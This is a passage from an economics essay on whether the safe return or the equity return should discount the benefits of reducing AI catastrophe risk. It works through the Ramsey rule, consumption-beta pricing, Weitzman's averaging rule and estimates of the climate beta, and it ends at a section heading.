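# Safe or equity returns: which market rate should discount the benefits of reducing AI catastrophe risk

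## The two market returns and the spending they are used to value

Economists use discounting to compare money spent now with benefits that arrive later. The discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit's value falls for each year of waiting, and the present value is what the benefit is worth today after that reduction. Governments use this method to evaluate roads, dams and cuts in carbon emissions. It applies equally to a mitigation project, meaning spending now that lowers the probability or severity of a later catastrophe involving artificial intelligence (AI). Examples include research on keeping AI systems under human control and defences against people who might use such systems to make weapons. The costs come early, while the benefit of preventing a disaster or reducing its damage may be ten or a hundred years away.

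Economists who take a discount rate from financial markets have two obvious candidates. Safe US government debt has returned about 1 percent a year after inflation, and shares have returned about 7 percent. Suppose that spending $1 million today would lower, by one in a million, the chance of a disaster that would cost $1.5 trillion ten years from now. The expected benefit is $1.5 million. Its present value is about $1.36 million at 1 percent a year and about $0.74 million at 7 percent, so the project is worth its cost only at the lower rate.

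### The Ramsey rule

The usual starting point for thinking about discount rates is a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician of the 1920s. In a world without risk,

r = δ + γg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, where consumption means the goods and services people use. Pure time preference, δ, is the rate at which people discount future wellbeing itself, rather than future consumption. Relative risk aversion, γ, is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. It is called risk aversion because someone who values an extra dollar much more when poor than when rich will pay to avoid swings between the two. The Ramsey rule has no such swings, so there γ only measures how much less an extra dollar matters to people who will be richer than we are.

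In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2007) offered a "trio of twos" as his guess at what most economists would find reasonable: δ of 2 percent, g of 2 percent and γ of 2. With γ of 2, the value of an extra unit of consumption falls by about 4 percent a year if consumption grows by 2 percent a year. Adding 2 percent for impatience gives a discount rate of 6 percent.

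Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, used the same rule with δ at 0.1 percent, γ at 1 and g at 1.3 percent, and got a much different rate of 1.4 percent. Most of the disagreement comes from two ways of choosing the numbers. Stern's was largely a prescriptive calibration, in which the economist sets the parameters by ethical argument; he put δ near zero on the principle that all generations count equally. A descriptive calibration sets them to match observed market behaviour, such as how much people save and what return they require on an investment. Weitzman objected that nobody behaves as if Stern's numbers were true. In a simple model of a family that plans for its descendants, the share of its long-run income that it saves is (r − δ)/(γr). If δ is zero and γ is 1, the family saves all its income, whatever the interest rate. The trio of twos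 gives a savings rate of one third. Weitzman did allow that Stern may have a point in doubting that market behaviour should determine how much our great-grandchildren count.

That disagreement can greatly change the estimated value of a policy. Weitzman considered a policy that costs 1 percent of national income now and prevents a loss of 5 percent of national income a century later. The benefits are 4.5 times the cost with Stern's parameters, but about a tenth of the cost with a growth rate of 2 percent and a discount rate of 6 percent.

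An economist who takes the descriptive approach must still decide "which real-world interest rate to use", as Weitzman (2013) puts it in *A Primer on Discounting Climate Risks*. If every asset paid a known sum, all assets would have the same return, because people would sell an asset that returned 1 percent and buy one that returned 7 until the prices had moved far enough to make the returns equal. But shares can lose half their value in a slump, so investors want a higher average return on them than on an asset whose payoff they know. Markets therefore offer a range of returns, each attached to a particular kind of risk, and the r in Ramsey's formula no longer corresponds to a single return.

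### Where 1 percent and 7 percent come from

In his 2007 review, Weitzman put the risk-free rate at about 1 percent, based on short-term Treasury bills, which are loans to the US government for a year or less. The risk-free rate is the real return on an asset that pays the same in every future state. He put the equity return at about 7 percent, based on broad indexes of publicly traded shares. Economists use the equity return as a stand-in for the return on a claim to the whole economy, and Weitzman doubted that other measures of that return would make much difference.

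Longer records roughly match his figures. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, put the real return on US shares from 1900 to 2025 at 6.6 percent a year, against 1.6 percent on long-term government bonds and 0.5 percent on bills. A dollar invested at the start of 1900 had grown by the end of 2025 to $3,296 in constant purchasing power if held in shares, and to $1.80 if held in bills. Shares also did better than bonds and bills in all 21 countries with unbroken records.

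These are past averages, and current prices look rather different, especially for safe assets. Since 1997 the US Treasury has sold inflation-protected bonds (TIPS), whose principal rises with consumer prices. A buyer who holds one to maturity knows the real return in advance, except for what the twice-yearly interest payments will earn when reinvested. The ten-year bond yielded 2.95 percent above inflation on 3 December 2026 (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). The thirty-year bond yielded 2.96 percent on 4 August (Federal Reserve 2026, *H.15 Selected Interest Rates*). The ten-year yield was only 2.40 percent that day and has risen since, so the thirty-year yield has probably passed 3 percent.

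These numbers are high by recent standards. Enna (2026) reports in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* that an August auction of thirty-year TIPS produced the highest real yield for that term since October 2001. He attributes the year's rise mostly to the inflation that followed the war in Iran and to heavy borrowing by government and companies. The same kind of bond yielded very roughly 1 percent when Weitzman wrote his primer in 2013, so the long-term safe rate has about tripled since then.

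Short-term bills have not followed. Three-month bills paid about 3.7 percent in early August, before inflation, and Lange gives consumer price inflation of 4.1 percent for the year to October, so their real return was about zero. Thirty-year bonds are also considered "safe", but their real return is about 3 percentage points higher. The bond is the better match for a benefit thirty years away, because a bill's return is fixed for only three months, and someone who keeps replacing bills for thirty years cannot know today what they will earn overall. One percent is still a fair summary of what safe assets have paid in the past, but it is well below the return the market now offers on a guaranteed payment in 2056.

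The expected return on shares is harder to estimate because no contract fixes it, so economists have to rely on forecasts. The median forecast in the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) was that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would return 7.00 percent a year over ten years. Unlike the historical 7 percent, this figure includes inflation. The same forecasters expected consumer prices to rise by 2.30 percent a year, which implies a real return of about 4.6 percent. Some investment firms expect less. PGIM's *2026 Capital Market Assumptions* (2026) forecasts that large US companies will return 5.2 percent a year over the next decade, less than the 5.6 percent it forecasts for long-term Treasury bonds. AQR, another investment firm, put the expected real return on a global portfolio of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds at 3.4 percent,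 compared with a long-run US average of nearly 5 percent.

On these numbers, the gap between the two rates has shrunk from a historical 6 points to about 2. In February 2026, around the time of the Philadelphia survey, the Treasury sold thirty-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.47 percent, about 2 points below the forecasters' figure for shares.

A descriptive economist has to choose between long-run averages and current prices as well as between bonds and shares. One argument for averages is that the ten-year real yield moved by more than half a percentage point between August and December, and it would be odd for the value of preventing a catastrophe to change with it. But current prices show what the money could earn if it weren't spent on mitigation, and that seems the stronger consideration for benefits up to thirty years away. Beyond thirty years, the Treasury sells no inflation-protected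 bond, so economists have little except historical returns to rely on. Most of the literature on discounting still uses rates of 1 and 7 percent.

### What the choice does to a distant benefit

A benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of B × e^(−rt), where r is the discount rate and e is about 2.718. This formula discounts continuously; discounting once a year gives slightly different figures, but the difference doesn't matter here. The table shows the present value of a benefit of 1 at the two historical rates, and also at 3 percent (close to the current safe yield) and 4.6 percent (close to the forecast return on shares).

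| Years until the benefit | 1% | 3% | 4.6% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.0009 |
| 150 | 0.22 | 0.011 | 0.0010 | 0.00003 |

For a benefit ten years away, the present values given by the two historical rates differ by a factor of 1.8. That is enough to change the verdict on a marginal project, but not on a very good or very bad one. The factor grows to about 400 at a hundred years and, as Weitzman pointed out, to more than eight thousand at a hundred and fifty. The current rates are much closer together, and the present values they give differ by a factor of about 5 at a hundred years.

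Carbon emissions show how much the discount rate can matter for policy. Weitzman's primer collects estimates, in 2007 dollars, of the harm done by one extra ton of carbon dioxide. The harm is $1 at a discount rate of 7 percent, $21 at 3 percent (the rate a US government working group preferred), and $266 at 1 percent.

Someone unsure which of the two rates is right needs to average the present values they give, rather than split the difference and use 4 percent. Over long periods, this average implies a rate much closer to the lower one, even if the lower rate has only a moderate chance of being correct. Weitzman worked through the case of an economist who gives even odds to 6 percent and to Stern's 1.4 percent as the right rate for a benefit a century away. The present value at 6 percent is so small that nearly all of the average comes from the value at 1.4 percent. The result is the same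 as discounting at about 2 percent, well below the midpoint of 3.7 percent.

### Two horizons

Many people who worry about AI expect the danger within a decade or two. Over that period, the discount rate would hardly matter for a disaster that did all its damage at once, such as an attack that destroyed a year's output, since the first row of the table shows a factor of less than 2. The rate matters more for a catastrophe that would take away many years of consumption, because a project that prevents one has two horizons: the years until the catastrophe would strike, and the length of the future that the project saves.

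If preventing a catastrophe ten years away is worth 1 unit in every year afterwards for thirty years, the present value of that benefit is about 23 at a discount rate of 1 percent and about 6 at 7 percent. If the benefit lasts indefinitely, the values are about 90 and 7, which differ by a factor of 13. The ten-year wait accounts for a factor of 1.8, and the length of the future accounts for the remaining factor of 7, which would apply even if the catastrophe were due tomorrow. If the catastrophe were fifty years away, the overall factor would be about 140. Believing that the danger is close therefore weakens the effect of the discount rate without removing it, and how much remains depends on how long the benefit lasts.

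A constant yearly benefit is a simplification. If the benefit instead grows with the economy at 2 percent a year, its total discounted value is finite at a discount rate of 7 percent but has no limit at 1 percent, because each later year then adds more than the one before. But the return that investors accept on government debt is the wrong rate for a benefit that rises and falls with the economy, since such a benefit is no safer than the economy. The unlimited total therefore doesn't prove that mitigation is infinitely valuable.

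The right return therefore depends on whether mitigation brings its largest benefit in futures where people are rich or in futures where they are poor. Economists measure this with beta, the percentage change in a project's benefit that goes with a 1 percent change in consumption. A safe bond pays the same in both futures, while a share pays more when the economy has done well. Fire insurance pays after the house has burned down, and people buy it even though on average they get back less than they put in. Weitzman came to think that spending to slow climate change was best seen as insurance against a small chance of ruin, although the standard models of the time treated its benefits like shares. The rate for AI risk depends on whether the benefit of preventing a catastrophe behaves like a bond, a share or insurance.

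## How correlation with consumption sets a project's discount rate

An extra dollar is worth more to people in a future where they are poor than in one where they are rich. In the 1970s the economists Mark Rubinstein, Robert Lucas and Douglas Breeden used this observation to build a theory of asset prices called the consumption-based capital asset pricing model. In this model, a project's discount rate depends on its beta. Economists apply the model to public spending as well as shares.

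Suppose that consumption per person in thirty years is equally likely to have doubled or to be the same as today. Suppose also that relative risk aversion, γ, is 2, so the value of an extra unit of consumption is proportional to 1/c², where c is consumption. Ignoring impatience, a unit that arrives in the rich future is worth a quarter of a unit today, and one that arrives in the poor future is worth a full unit. The table compares three assets that all pay 1.5 on average.

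| Asset | Pays if consumption doubles | Pays if consumption is unchanged | Value today | Implied discount rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 1.6% |
| Share | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.3% |
| Insurance | 1 | 2 | 1.13 | 1.0% |

The share is worth less than the bond because it pays most when people need the money least, and the insurance is worth more for the opposite reason. The share's payoff is proportional to consumption, so its beta is 1. The insurance's payoff is proportional to 1/c, so its beta is −1. The bond's beta is 0.

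Economists call the weights in this example, a quarter and one, values of the stochastic discount factor. A state is one way the future could turn out, and the factor's value for a state is today's value of one unit of consumption in that state, divided by the state's probability.

### From two futures to a formula

Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018), in *The climate beta*, derive the general rule from a single consumer who stands for the whole population. The consumer's wellbeing over time is

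W = Σ e^(−δt) E[u(c_t)]

Here u(c_t) is the wellbeing that comes from consuming c_t in year t, δ is pure time preference, and E is the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. A project adds a small benefit B_t to consumption in year t. Each unit of it raises wellbeing by u′(c_t), the marginal utility of consumption, which is large when c_t is small. Dividing by the marginal utility of consumption today converts the gain into today's consumption:

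present value of B_t = e^(−δt) E[B_t u′(c_t)] / u′(c_0)

This formula multiplies the benefit in each state by the stochastic discount factor, e^(−δt) u′(c_t)/u′(c_0), and then takes the average. It contains no project discount rate, but one can always find a rate r for which the discounted expected benefit, e^(−rt) E[B_t], equals the present value. This rate generally differs between projects and years. Dietz and colleagues make three assumptions under which r follows a simple rule.

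The consumer has constant relative risk aversion, so marginal utility is u′(c) = c^(−γ), with the same γ at every level of consumption. The stochastic discount factor therefore depends only on how much consumption has grown.

The expected benefit has a constant elasticity, β, with respect to consumption, so the average of B_t across all states with the same consumption c_t is c_t^β. The same β describes how the benefit moves with the economy in good times and bad. Other sources of uncertainty in the benefit average out.

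Consumption is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of its growth over t years has a normal distribution with mean μt and variance σ²t. Growth in one year is independent of growth in the next. These assumptions make the averages easy to compute. They also make the discount rate the same at every horizon, because uncertainty builds up at a steady pace.

Set consumption today to 1 and write x for the logarithm of c_t. The expected benefit is E[e^(βx)], and the benefit weighted by marginal utility is E[e^((β−γ)x)]. For a normal variable with mean μt and variance σ²t, the average of e^(kx) is e^((kμ + 0.5k²σ²)t) for any number k. Using this once with k = β − γ and once with k = β gives

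r = δ − [(β − γ)μ + 0.5(β − γ)²σ²] + [βμ + 0.5β²σ²]

The terms in βμ and β² cancel, which leaves

r = rf + βπ, where rf = δ + γμ − 0.5γ²σ² and π = γσ²

The first two terms of the risk-free rate, rf, are the Ramsey rule. In *Evaluation of long-dated investments under uncertain growth trend, volatility and catastrophes*, Gollier (2012) calls γμ a wealth effect, because people in a growing economy need a good return before they will transfer consumption to a richer future. The last term is a precautionary effect. People save more when the future is uncertain, so they accept a lower return on a safe asset. The risk premium, π, is the extra return they require on a claim that moves one for one with the economy, and each project's beta scales this premium up or down.

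The derivation requires a benefit that is small in every state. A project that makes a later AI catastrophe slightly less severe meets this condition. A project that slightly lowers the probability of a catastrophe may not, because the gain may be enormous in the rare futures where it prevents one. Its value is then the change in probability multiplied by the whole difference in wellbeing with and without a catastrophe, which marginal utility alone cannot measure.

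### What counts as risk

A project can be very uncertain and still have a beta of zero. Research on controlling AI systems, for example, may fail completely. But if it is as likely to fail in rich futures as in poor ones, the possibility of failure lowers the expected benefit without changing the discount rate. Adding one such project to the economy has almost no effect on the total risk people bear.

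A 1970 theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind shows that when a government spreads a project's risk over a large population, the risk to each person becomes negligible. Many governments went further and concluded that all public projects should have a single discount rate. But the theorem assumes that the project's benefit is independent of the rest of the economy, as Cherbonnier and Gollier (2020) point out in *Risk-adjusted social discount rates*. It does not apply to systematic risk, which moves with total consumption, because spreading a loss widely helps little if the loss arrives when everyone is already poorer.

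Gollier (2025), in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*, lists public projects that act as insurance, such as earthquake-resistant building standards, extra capacity to treat patients in a pandemic, and a strategic petroleum reserve. By contrast, added capacity in a transport or energy network is usually most valuable when the economy is doing well, because people use it most then. He also cites his survey with van der Ploeg and Zheng, in which more than 75 percent of the economists who answered favoured adjusting discount rates for a project's risk. However, estimating a project's beta is often hard.

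With a long enough record, an economist can estimate beta by plotting the logarithm of the benefit against the logarithm of consumption and measuring the slope. Cherbonnier and Gollier show that this works when the points lie around a straight line but can mislead otherwise. The benefit of a power line, for example, rises with demand until the line reaches capacity, then rises more slowly.

For new projects, they estimate beta from how demand responds to income. French electricity demand rises by about 0.4 percent when income rises by 1 percent, and they put the beta of a generic investment in electricity between 0.27 and 0.4. The sign of beta can depend on who receives the benefit. A cable between France and Spain has a positive beta for Spain but a negative one for France, the main exporter, because a French recession frees electricity to sell abroad.

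There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a slope, so the beta of mitigation has to come from reasoning about how the benefit arises. Cherbonnier and Gollier cite evidence that in rich countries, the amount people will pay to reduce their risk of death rises less than in proportion to their income. If so, a project whose only benefit was to save a fixed number of lives, whatever the state of the economy, would have a beta between 0 and 1.

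### The rates for different betas

With γ of 2 and a standard deviation of consumption growth, σ, of 4 percent, the formula for π gives a risk premium of only 0.32 percentage points. Shares have outperformed safe debt by 6 points, and this mismatch is known as the equity premium puzzle. Descriptive economists therefore usually keep the rule r = rf + βπ but take both rf and π from markets. The table applies this approach to historical returns of 1 percent on safe debt and 7 percent on shares, and to current returns of about 3 and 4.6 percent.

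| Beta of the benefit | Rate at historical returns | Rate at current returns |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5% | 1.4% |
| 0 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 7% | 4.6% |

A negative discount rate follows the same logic as fire insurance, because most of the expected benefit would arrive in futures where people need it badly. At −5 percent, an expected benefit of 1 unit thirty years from now is worth about 4.5 today. At current returns, it is worth only about 0.66. The premium is also smaller at current returns, so beta matters much less. Moving beta from −1 to 1 changes the rate by 3.2 points, compared with 12 at historical returns.

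The −5 percent is also the least trustworthy number in the table, because it depends on consumption being lognormal. If σ is 4 percent, a 40 percent fall in consumption in one year lies about thirteen standard deviations below the average, so the model behind the simple rule effectively excludes disasters. In Gollier's 2012 paper, which allows for rare economic catastrophes, the risk premium is far from proportional to beta. We could then infer from mitigation's negative beta that its discount rate is below the risk-free rate, but not how far below.

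Growth shocks may also persist, so that bad years come in runs and uncertainty builds up faster than the model assumes. Gollier's *Discounting and Growth* shows that the risk-free rate then falls as the horizon lengthens, while the risk premium rises. If beta is less than half of γ, the fall in the risk-free rate outweighs the rise in the premium, and the project's discount rate declines as the horizon lengthens. With γ of 2, the threshold is a beta of 1, so a project that pays like a share would have roughly the same rate at every horizon, while one that pays like a bond or insurance would have a lower rate for its more distant benefits.

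### Why a higher beta can make a project worth more

So far a high beta looks like a pure disadvantage, since it raises the discount rate. Dietz and colleagues point out that it also raises the benefit that one has to discount. If consumption today is 1, the expected benefit in year t is

E[B_t] = e^((βμ + 0.5β²σ²)t)

A benefit with a beta of 1 grows with the economy. One with a beta of 0 never grows, and one with a beta of −1 shrinks as people get richer. The term in σ² appears because the benefit is a curved function of growth, so that good surprises add more than equally large bad ones take away. Discounting this expected benefit at rf + βπ gives the present value in terms of beta:

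present value = e^((βμ + 0.5β²σ² − rf − βπ)t)

A higher beta increases this value whenever μ + βσ² is greater than π. Since π = γσ² in the model, the condition is the same as

β > γ − μ/σ²

This is their Proposition 1. In the United States over the last century, μ was about 2 percent and σ about 4 percent, so μ/σ² is 0.02/0.0016, or 12.5. With γ of 2, the threshold is 2 − 12.5, or −10.5. Almost every project has a beta above that, so Dietz and colleagues conclude that a higher beta makes most projects more valuable. For example, the expected benefit of a project with a beta of 1 grows by 2.08 percent a year, while its discount rate is only 0.32 points higher than that of a project with a beta of 0 that pays the same today. For benefits a hundred years away, the first project is worth nearly six times as much as the second.

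This conclusion depends heavily on the model's tiny risk premium. With a premium of π, the threshold is (π − μ)/σ². At the historical premium of 6 points, it is 25 instead of −10.5, so a higher beta makes every realistic project worth less. Dietz and colleagues try a γ of 10 to allow for the equity premium puzzle and get a threshold of −2.5, but in their formula that γ produces a premium of only 1.6 points. They also say they are inclined to accept a market premium of about 5 points for discounting, which would raise the threshold to almost 19. Current returns imply a premium of 1.6 points, which again gives a threshold of −2.5. A benefit that grows with the economy is worth more than a constant benefit of the same initial size only if the risk premium is less than about 2.1 points.

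Their warning against changing the discount rate while holding the expected benefit fixed still applies at any premium. Gollier (2013) notes in *A theory of rational short-termism with uncertain betas* that if two projects have the same expected benefit in every year, the one with the lower beta is worth more. But an economist who revises an estimate of one project's beta will usually have to revise its expected benefit too.

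Using a discount rate that does not match a project's beta can make a perpetual benefit seem infinitely valuable. The present value of such a benefit is B/(r − g), where B is the first payment, r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of the expected benefit. A benefit that grows with the economy at 2 percent a year has a beta of 1, so at a discount rate of 7 percent it is worth B/0.05, or 20 times its first payment. Its value seems unlimited at 1 percent only because that discount rate belongs to a project with a beta of 0. A constant benefit discounted at 1 percent is worth 100 times its first payment.

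No project can guarantee a benefit that grows by 2 percent a year forever, because consumption may grow more slowly, and in some of the futures where it does, the benefit would eventually be larger than the whole economy. If a project could guarantee this, 1 percent would be the right discount rate and the value would be infinite.

The opposite mistake is easier to make in practice. Suppose an analyst estimates that an AI catastrophe thirty years from now would destroy a tenth of the economy, converts this to dollars using the economy's current size, and discounts at 7 percent. That rate is for benefits that grow with the economy, which will be about 1.8 times larger by then if it grows 2 percent a year. By leaving out this growth, the analyst undervalues mitigation by almost half.

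### Weitzman's averaging rule

Weitzman proposed another way to handle a beta between 0 and 1. In his 2007 review he averaged the present values at the two rates, as he did for an economist unsure which rate is right, whereas the linear rule averages the rates themselves. With re for the equity return, his rule is

e^(−rt) = β e^(−re·t) + (1 − β) e^(−rf·t)

With a beta of 0.5, a safe return of 1 percent and an equity return of 7 percent, a payment of 1 due in 100 years has an average present value of about 0.18, almost all of it from the part discounted at 1 percent. This corresponds to a discount rate of 1.7 percent, compared with 4 percent under the linear rule, and makes the payment worth ten times as much today.

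Both rules are correct for the payoffs they apply to. The linear rule applies to a benefit with a constant elasticity to consumption, so a beta of 0.5 means the benefit is proportional to the square root of consumption. Weitzman explained in his 2013 primer that his rule applies to a benefit with two parts, a safe part that does not depend on the economy and a part proportional to it. His beta is the share of the expected benefit that comes from the second part. He assumed that neither part is negative, so his rule covers betas from 0 to 1 and excludes projects that act as insurance.

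The difference is greatest when consumption falls far below its expected level. If it fell to a hundredth of that level, a benefit proportional to its square root would fall to a tenth of its normal size, while a benefit that was half safe and half proportional to consumption would keep slightly more than half. Extra consumption is worth most in these futures, so the safe part accounts for most of the present value of a distant benefit.

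Gollier's 2013 paper identifies another assumption in Weitzman's rule. Beta stays at 0.5 only if the safe part makes up half of the expected benefit every year. But the economy-linked part grows with the economy, so the safe part's share falls unless something continually shifts the mix towards it. Without such a shift, a benefit that is half safe today would be about 12 percent safe after a century of 2 percent growth. Its discount rate at that horizon would be about 3.1 percent, roughly midway between the other two answers.

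| Benefit with a beta of 0.5 today | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant elasticity (linear rule) | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Half safe today, with the other half growing at 2% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Half safe in every year (Weitzman's rule) | 3.6% | 2.8% | 1.7% |

The choice of rule hardly matters for a benefit ten years away. It begins to matter at thirty years, and it can matter as much as beta for the distant years that a mitigation project might save.

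The middle row also applies to someone who does not know the beta and thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely. Gollier found that uncertainty about beta usually raises the discount rate at long horizons, towards the rate for the highest plausible beta, because the expected benefit is larger if beta is high. That result, like Proposition 1, relies on a small risk premium. With the model's premium of 0.32 points, even odds between 0 and 1 are equivalent to a beta of about 0.87 after a hundred years. With the historical premium of 6 points, the equivalent beta is about 0.35, so uncertainty lowers the rate.

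Weitzman suggested starting values of beta for projects without a track record, though he called them speculative. He proposed a beta near 1 for anything a private company could run, such as a transport network, and near 0 for benefits very unlike material wealth, such as repairing the ozone layer. For unique public projects he suggested 0.5, mainly to start a discussion. Reducing AI risk is certainly unique, but 0.5 is a poor default for it if the benefit might have a negative beta, which his range of 0 to 1 excludes.

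### The sign of beta

Papers in this literature quote betas for different things. The relevant one here is the beta of mitigation's benefits, which is positive if mitigation does the most good when people are rich.

Some authors refer to the beta of damages and mean the same thing, because the benefit of mitigation is the damage it avoids. If damages are larger in a richer world, mitigation has a positive beta. *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*, for instance, has a passage on the beta of climate damages. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) describes the climate beta first through damages and then through the returns to mitigation.

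The sign of beta reverses when an author treats the damage itself as an asset with a negative payoff. An article from the Cato Institute reports that many economists see climate risk as a potential hedge because they expect climate change to cause larger losses if growth is high than if it is low. Such losses narrow the gap between rich and poor futures, as insurance would. Mitigation prevents the losses and so widens the gap, which gives it a positive beta and a discount rate above the risk-free rate. A reader who took "climate risk is a hedge" to mean that mitigation is a hedge would mistakenly put its discount rate below the risk-free rate.

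## What studies of climate change found

Economists have been estimating the beta of climate change mitigation for more than twenty years. Published values of this climate beta range from −19 to well above 1, mostly because economists treat different things as uncertain.

### The early disagreement

Climate economists used to discount at the long-run return on shares. In *Discounting and Uncertainty in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, Howarth (2003) objected that most of this return is a reward for bearing risk, while cutting emissions reduces risk. He proposed using the return on risk-free assets, which he put between 0 and 2.6 percent, and adjusting the expected benefits for the value of reducing risk.

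This adjustment replaces an uncertain benefit with its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed payment that people would value equally. The insurance in the earlier two-future example pays 1.5 on average, but its certainty equivalent is 1.8. Discounting 1.8 at the risk-free rate gives the same present value as discounting 1.5 at a suitably lower rate. An analyst who used both 1.8 and the lower rate would count the insurance value twice. According to Dietz and colleagues, Howarth also suggested that the climate beta was negative, but did not analyse this in detail.

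Sandsmark and Vennemo (2007), in *A portfolio approach to climate investments*, built the first explicit model in which climate mitigation has a negative beta. They asked whether mitigation could be worthwhile despite a low expected return. The usual theory of asset prices takes the economy's risks as given, but in their model the economy and the environment affect each other, so mitigation changes the risk itself. They treated only one thing as uncertain, which was how much output a given amount of warming would destroy. If warming turns out to be very harmful, people are poorer and each ton of carbon avoided is worth more. Mitigation's returns are therefore highest in futures where people are poorer, which makes its beta negative.

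Weitzman's review of the Stern report, published the same year, pointed out that mitigation need not resemble either government debt or shares. The standard climate models of the time treated it more like shares, because they represented damage as a percentage of output. If a certain amount of warming costs 3 percent of output, an economy twice as large loses twice as much. The benefit of preventing that warming is then proportional to the size of the economy, which means a beta of 1, so the choice of damage equation largely settled which rate to use.

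William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built several of these models, tested the correlation in 2011. He ran his RICE model of the world's economy and climate 2,000 times, varying 16 uncertain quantities, including productivity growth and climate sensitivity. Hotter futures were richer on average, because faster productivity growth raised both consumption and emissions, and this effect outweighed the uncertainty about the climate and about damage.

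Nordhaus illustrated the result with an example in which hurricanes flood the beach houses of very rich people, and only in futures where incomes are very high. In that case, people who are not rich today should not pay a large insurance premium to protect those houses. He described this as a negative risk premium on outcomes with severe climate change, which means the benefits of mitigation have a positive beta. He also said that he and the Stern review had earlier mistakenly applied risk aversion only to the range of possible climate damage, without accounting for how rich people would be when the damage occurred.

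Nordhaus's evidence is indirect because he correlated consumption with temperature, whereas beta depends on the benefit of avoiding one more ton of emissions. A hotter world will usually gain more from avoiding a ton, but temperature is not a direct measure of that benefit. Nordhaus called his result suggestive because it depended on the model and on the ranges he chose for the uncertain quantities.

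### Growth and damage pull in opposite directions

Dietz and colleagues explain the disagreement with a model small enough to solve by hand. Warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide that people have emitted so far, and emissions are proportional to output, Y. Damage as a share of output, D, rises with warming raised to some power k, so

D = hY^k

Here h combines the carbon intensity of production, the warming caused by each ton, and the harm caused by warming. If k is 1, each extra degree does as much harm as the one before. Most economists think k is greater than 1, so later degrees do more harm.

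People consume a fixed share of what remains after damage, so consumption is proportional to Y(1 − D), where Y is output and D is the fraction lost to damage. The saving from avoiding one ton of emissions equals output times the slope of the damage curve, and this saving is proportional to Y^k.

Suppose first that only economic growth is uncertain. If output is 1 percent higher, the benefit is k percent higher, while consumption rises by slightly less than 1 percent because damage takes a larger share. Dividing one change by the other gives

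β = k(1 − D) / (1 − (k + 1)D)

When damage is small, this is close to k. With k of 2 and damage of 5 percent of output, it is 2.24. Faster growth makes people richer and makes each avoided ton more valuable.

Suppose instead that growth is known, and only the warming per ton or the harm from warming is uncertain. If the harm is 1 percent greater than expected, the benefit of avoiding a ton is also 1 percent greater. Consumption falls, but only slightly. Damage of 5 percent of output leaves 95 percent, and adding one hundredth to the damage reduces what is left by 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 percent. Beta is therefore

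β = −(1 − D) / D = −0.95/0.05 = −19

Sandsmark and Vennemo included only uncertainty about harm, so their model could not have produced a positive beta. Nordhaus also included uncertainty about growth, which had a larger effect on beta.

### Does a richer world lose more?

Part of the positive beta comes from treating damage as a share of output, which economists call proportional or multiplicative damage. With additive damage, a given amount of warming destroys a fixed quantity of goods however large the economy is. Crop losses might be closer to additive if agriculture hardly grows as people get richer, while losses of buildings in coastal cities might be closer to proportional.

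When damage is proportional to output, growth raises the benefit of mitigation in two ways. A larger economy emits more, which raises warming, and if k is greater than 1, each extra ton then does more harm. A larger economy also loses more from the same warming. When damage is additive, only the first effect remains, so beta is about k − 1. The table gives the betas from the formulas in Dietz and colleagues when damage is 5 percent of output.

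| Power k in the damage curve | Growth uncertain, proportional damage | Growth uncertain, additive damage | Harm uncertain, either type of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | −0.49 | −19 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0 | −19 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.06 | −19 |
| 3 | 3.56 | 2.24 | −19 |

If damage is additive and k is 1, growth does not affect the benefit of cutting emissions, because each ton does the same harm in dollars whether the world is rich or poor. Any uncertainty about the size of that harm then makes beta negative. These two modelling choices, neither of which concerns finance, could therefore change the sign of the climate beta.

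There is little evidence on which type of damage is more realistic. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that economic growth may be developing countries' best defence against climate change, because richer people depend less on the weather and can protect themselves better. Damage would then be a smaller share of income as income rises. But the one set of estimates that Dietz and colleagues could find, by David Anthoff and Richard Tol, suggests that in most regions and periods damage grows with income, often more than proportionally. Those estimates come from another climate-economy model, so they partly reflect its builders' judgement.

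### Why a beta of −19 matters so little

Putting a beta of −19 into the rule from the previous section, with a risk-free rate of 1 percent and a risk premium of 6 points, gives a discount rate of −113 percent a year. That rate is nonsense because the premium comes from an economy in which growth is uncertain. If climate damage were the only uncertainty, consumption would hardly vary, and investors would want almost no premium for holding a claim on consumption.

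Beta is the slope of a line fitted through possible futures. If growth and harm are independent and their effects are roughly linear in logarithms, the overall beta is an average of their separate betas, weighted by how much each uncertainty contributes to the variance of consumption. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 4 percent and each year is independent, growth uncertainty gives consumption a century from now a standard deviation of 40 percent. If damage averages 5 percent of output, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percent of output, uncertainty about harm gives consumption a standard deviation of only about 2.6 percent.

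Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so uncertainty about harm accounts for only about 0.4 percent of the total variance. With proportional damage and k of 1, the overall beta is 0.996 × 1.06 + 0.004 × (−19), or about 0.97. Beta would fall to zero if uncertainty about harm accounted for about 5 percent of the variance. When damage is small and proportional, the required share is close to k times the fraction of output it destroys.

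Climate damage of a few percent of output has little effect on consumption compared with a century of uncertain growth. Beta might still be negative for a danger that could halve consumption, because uncertainty about that danger would account for much more of the variance in consumption.

### Simulating ten uncertainties together

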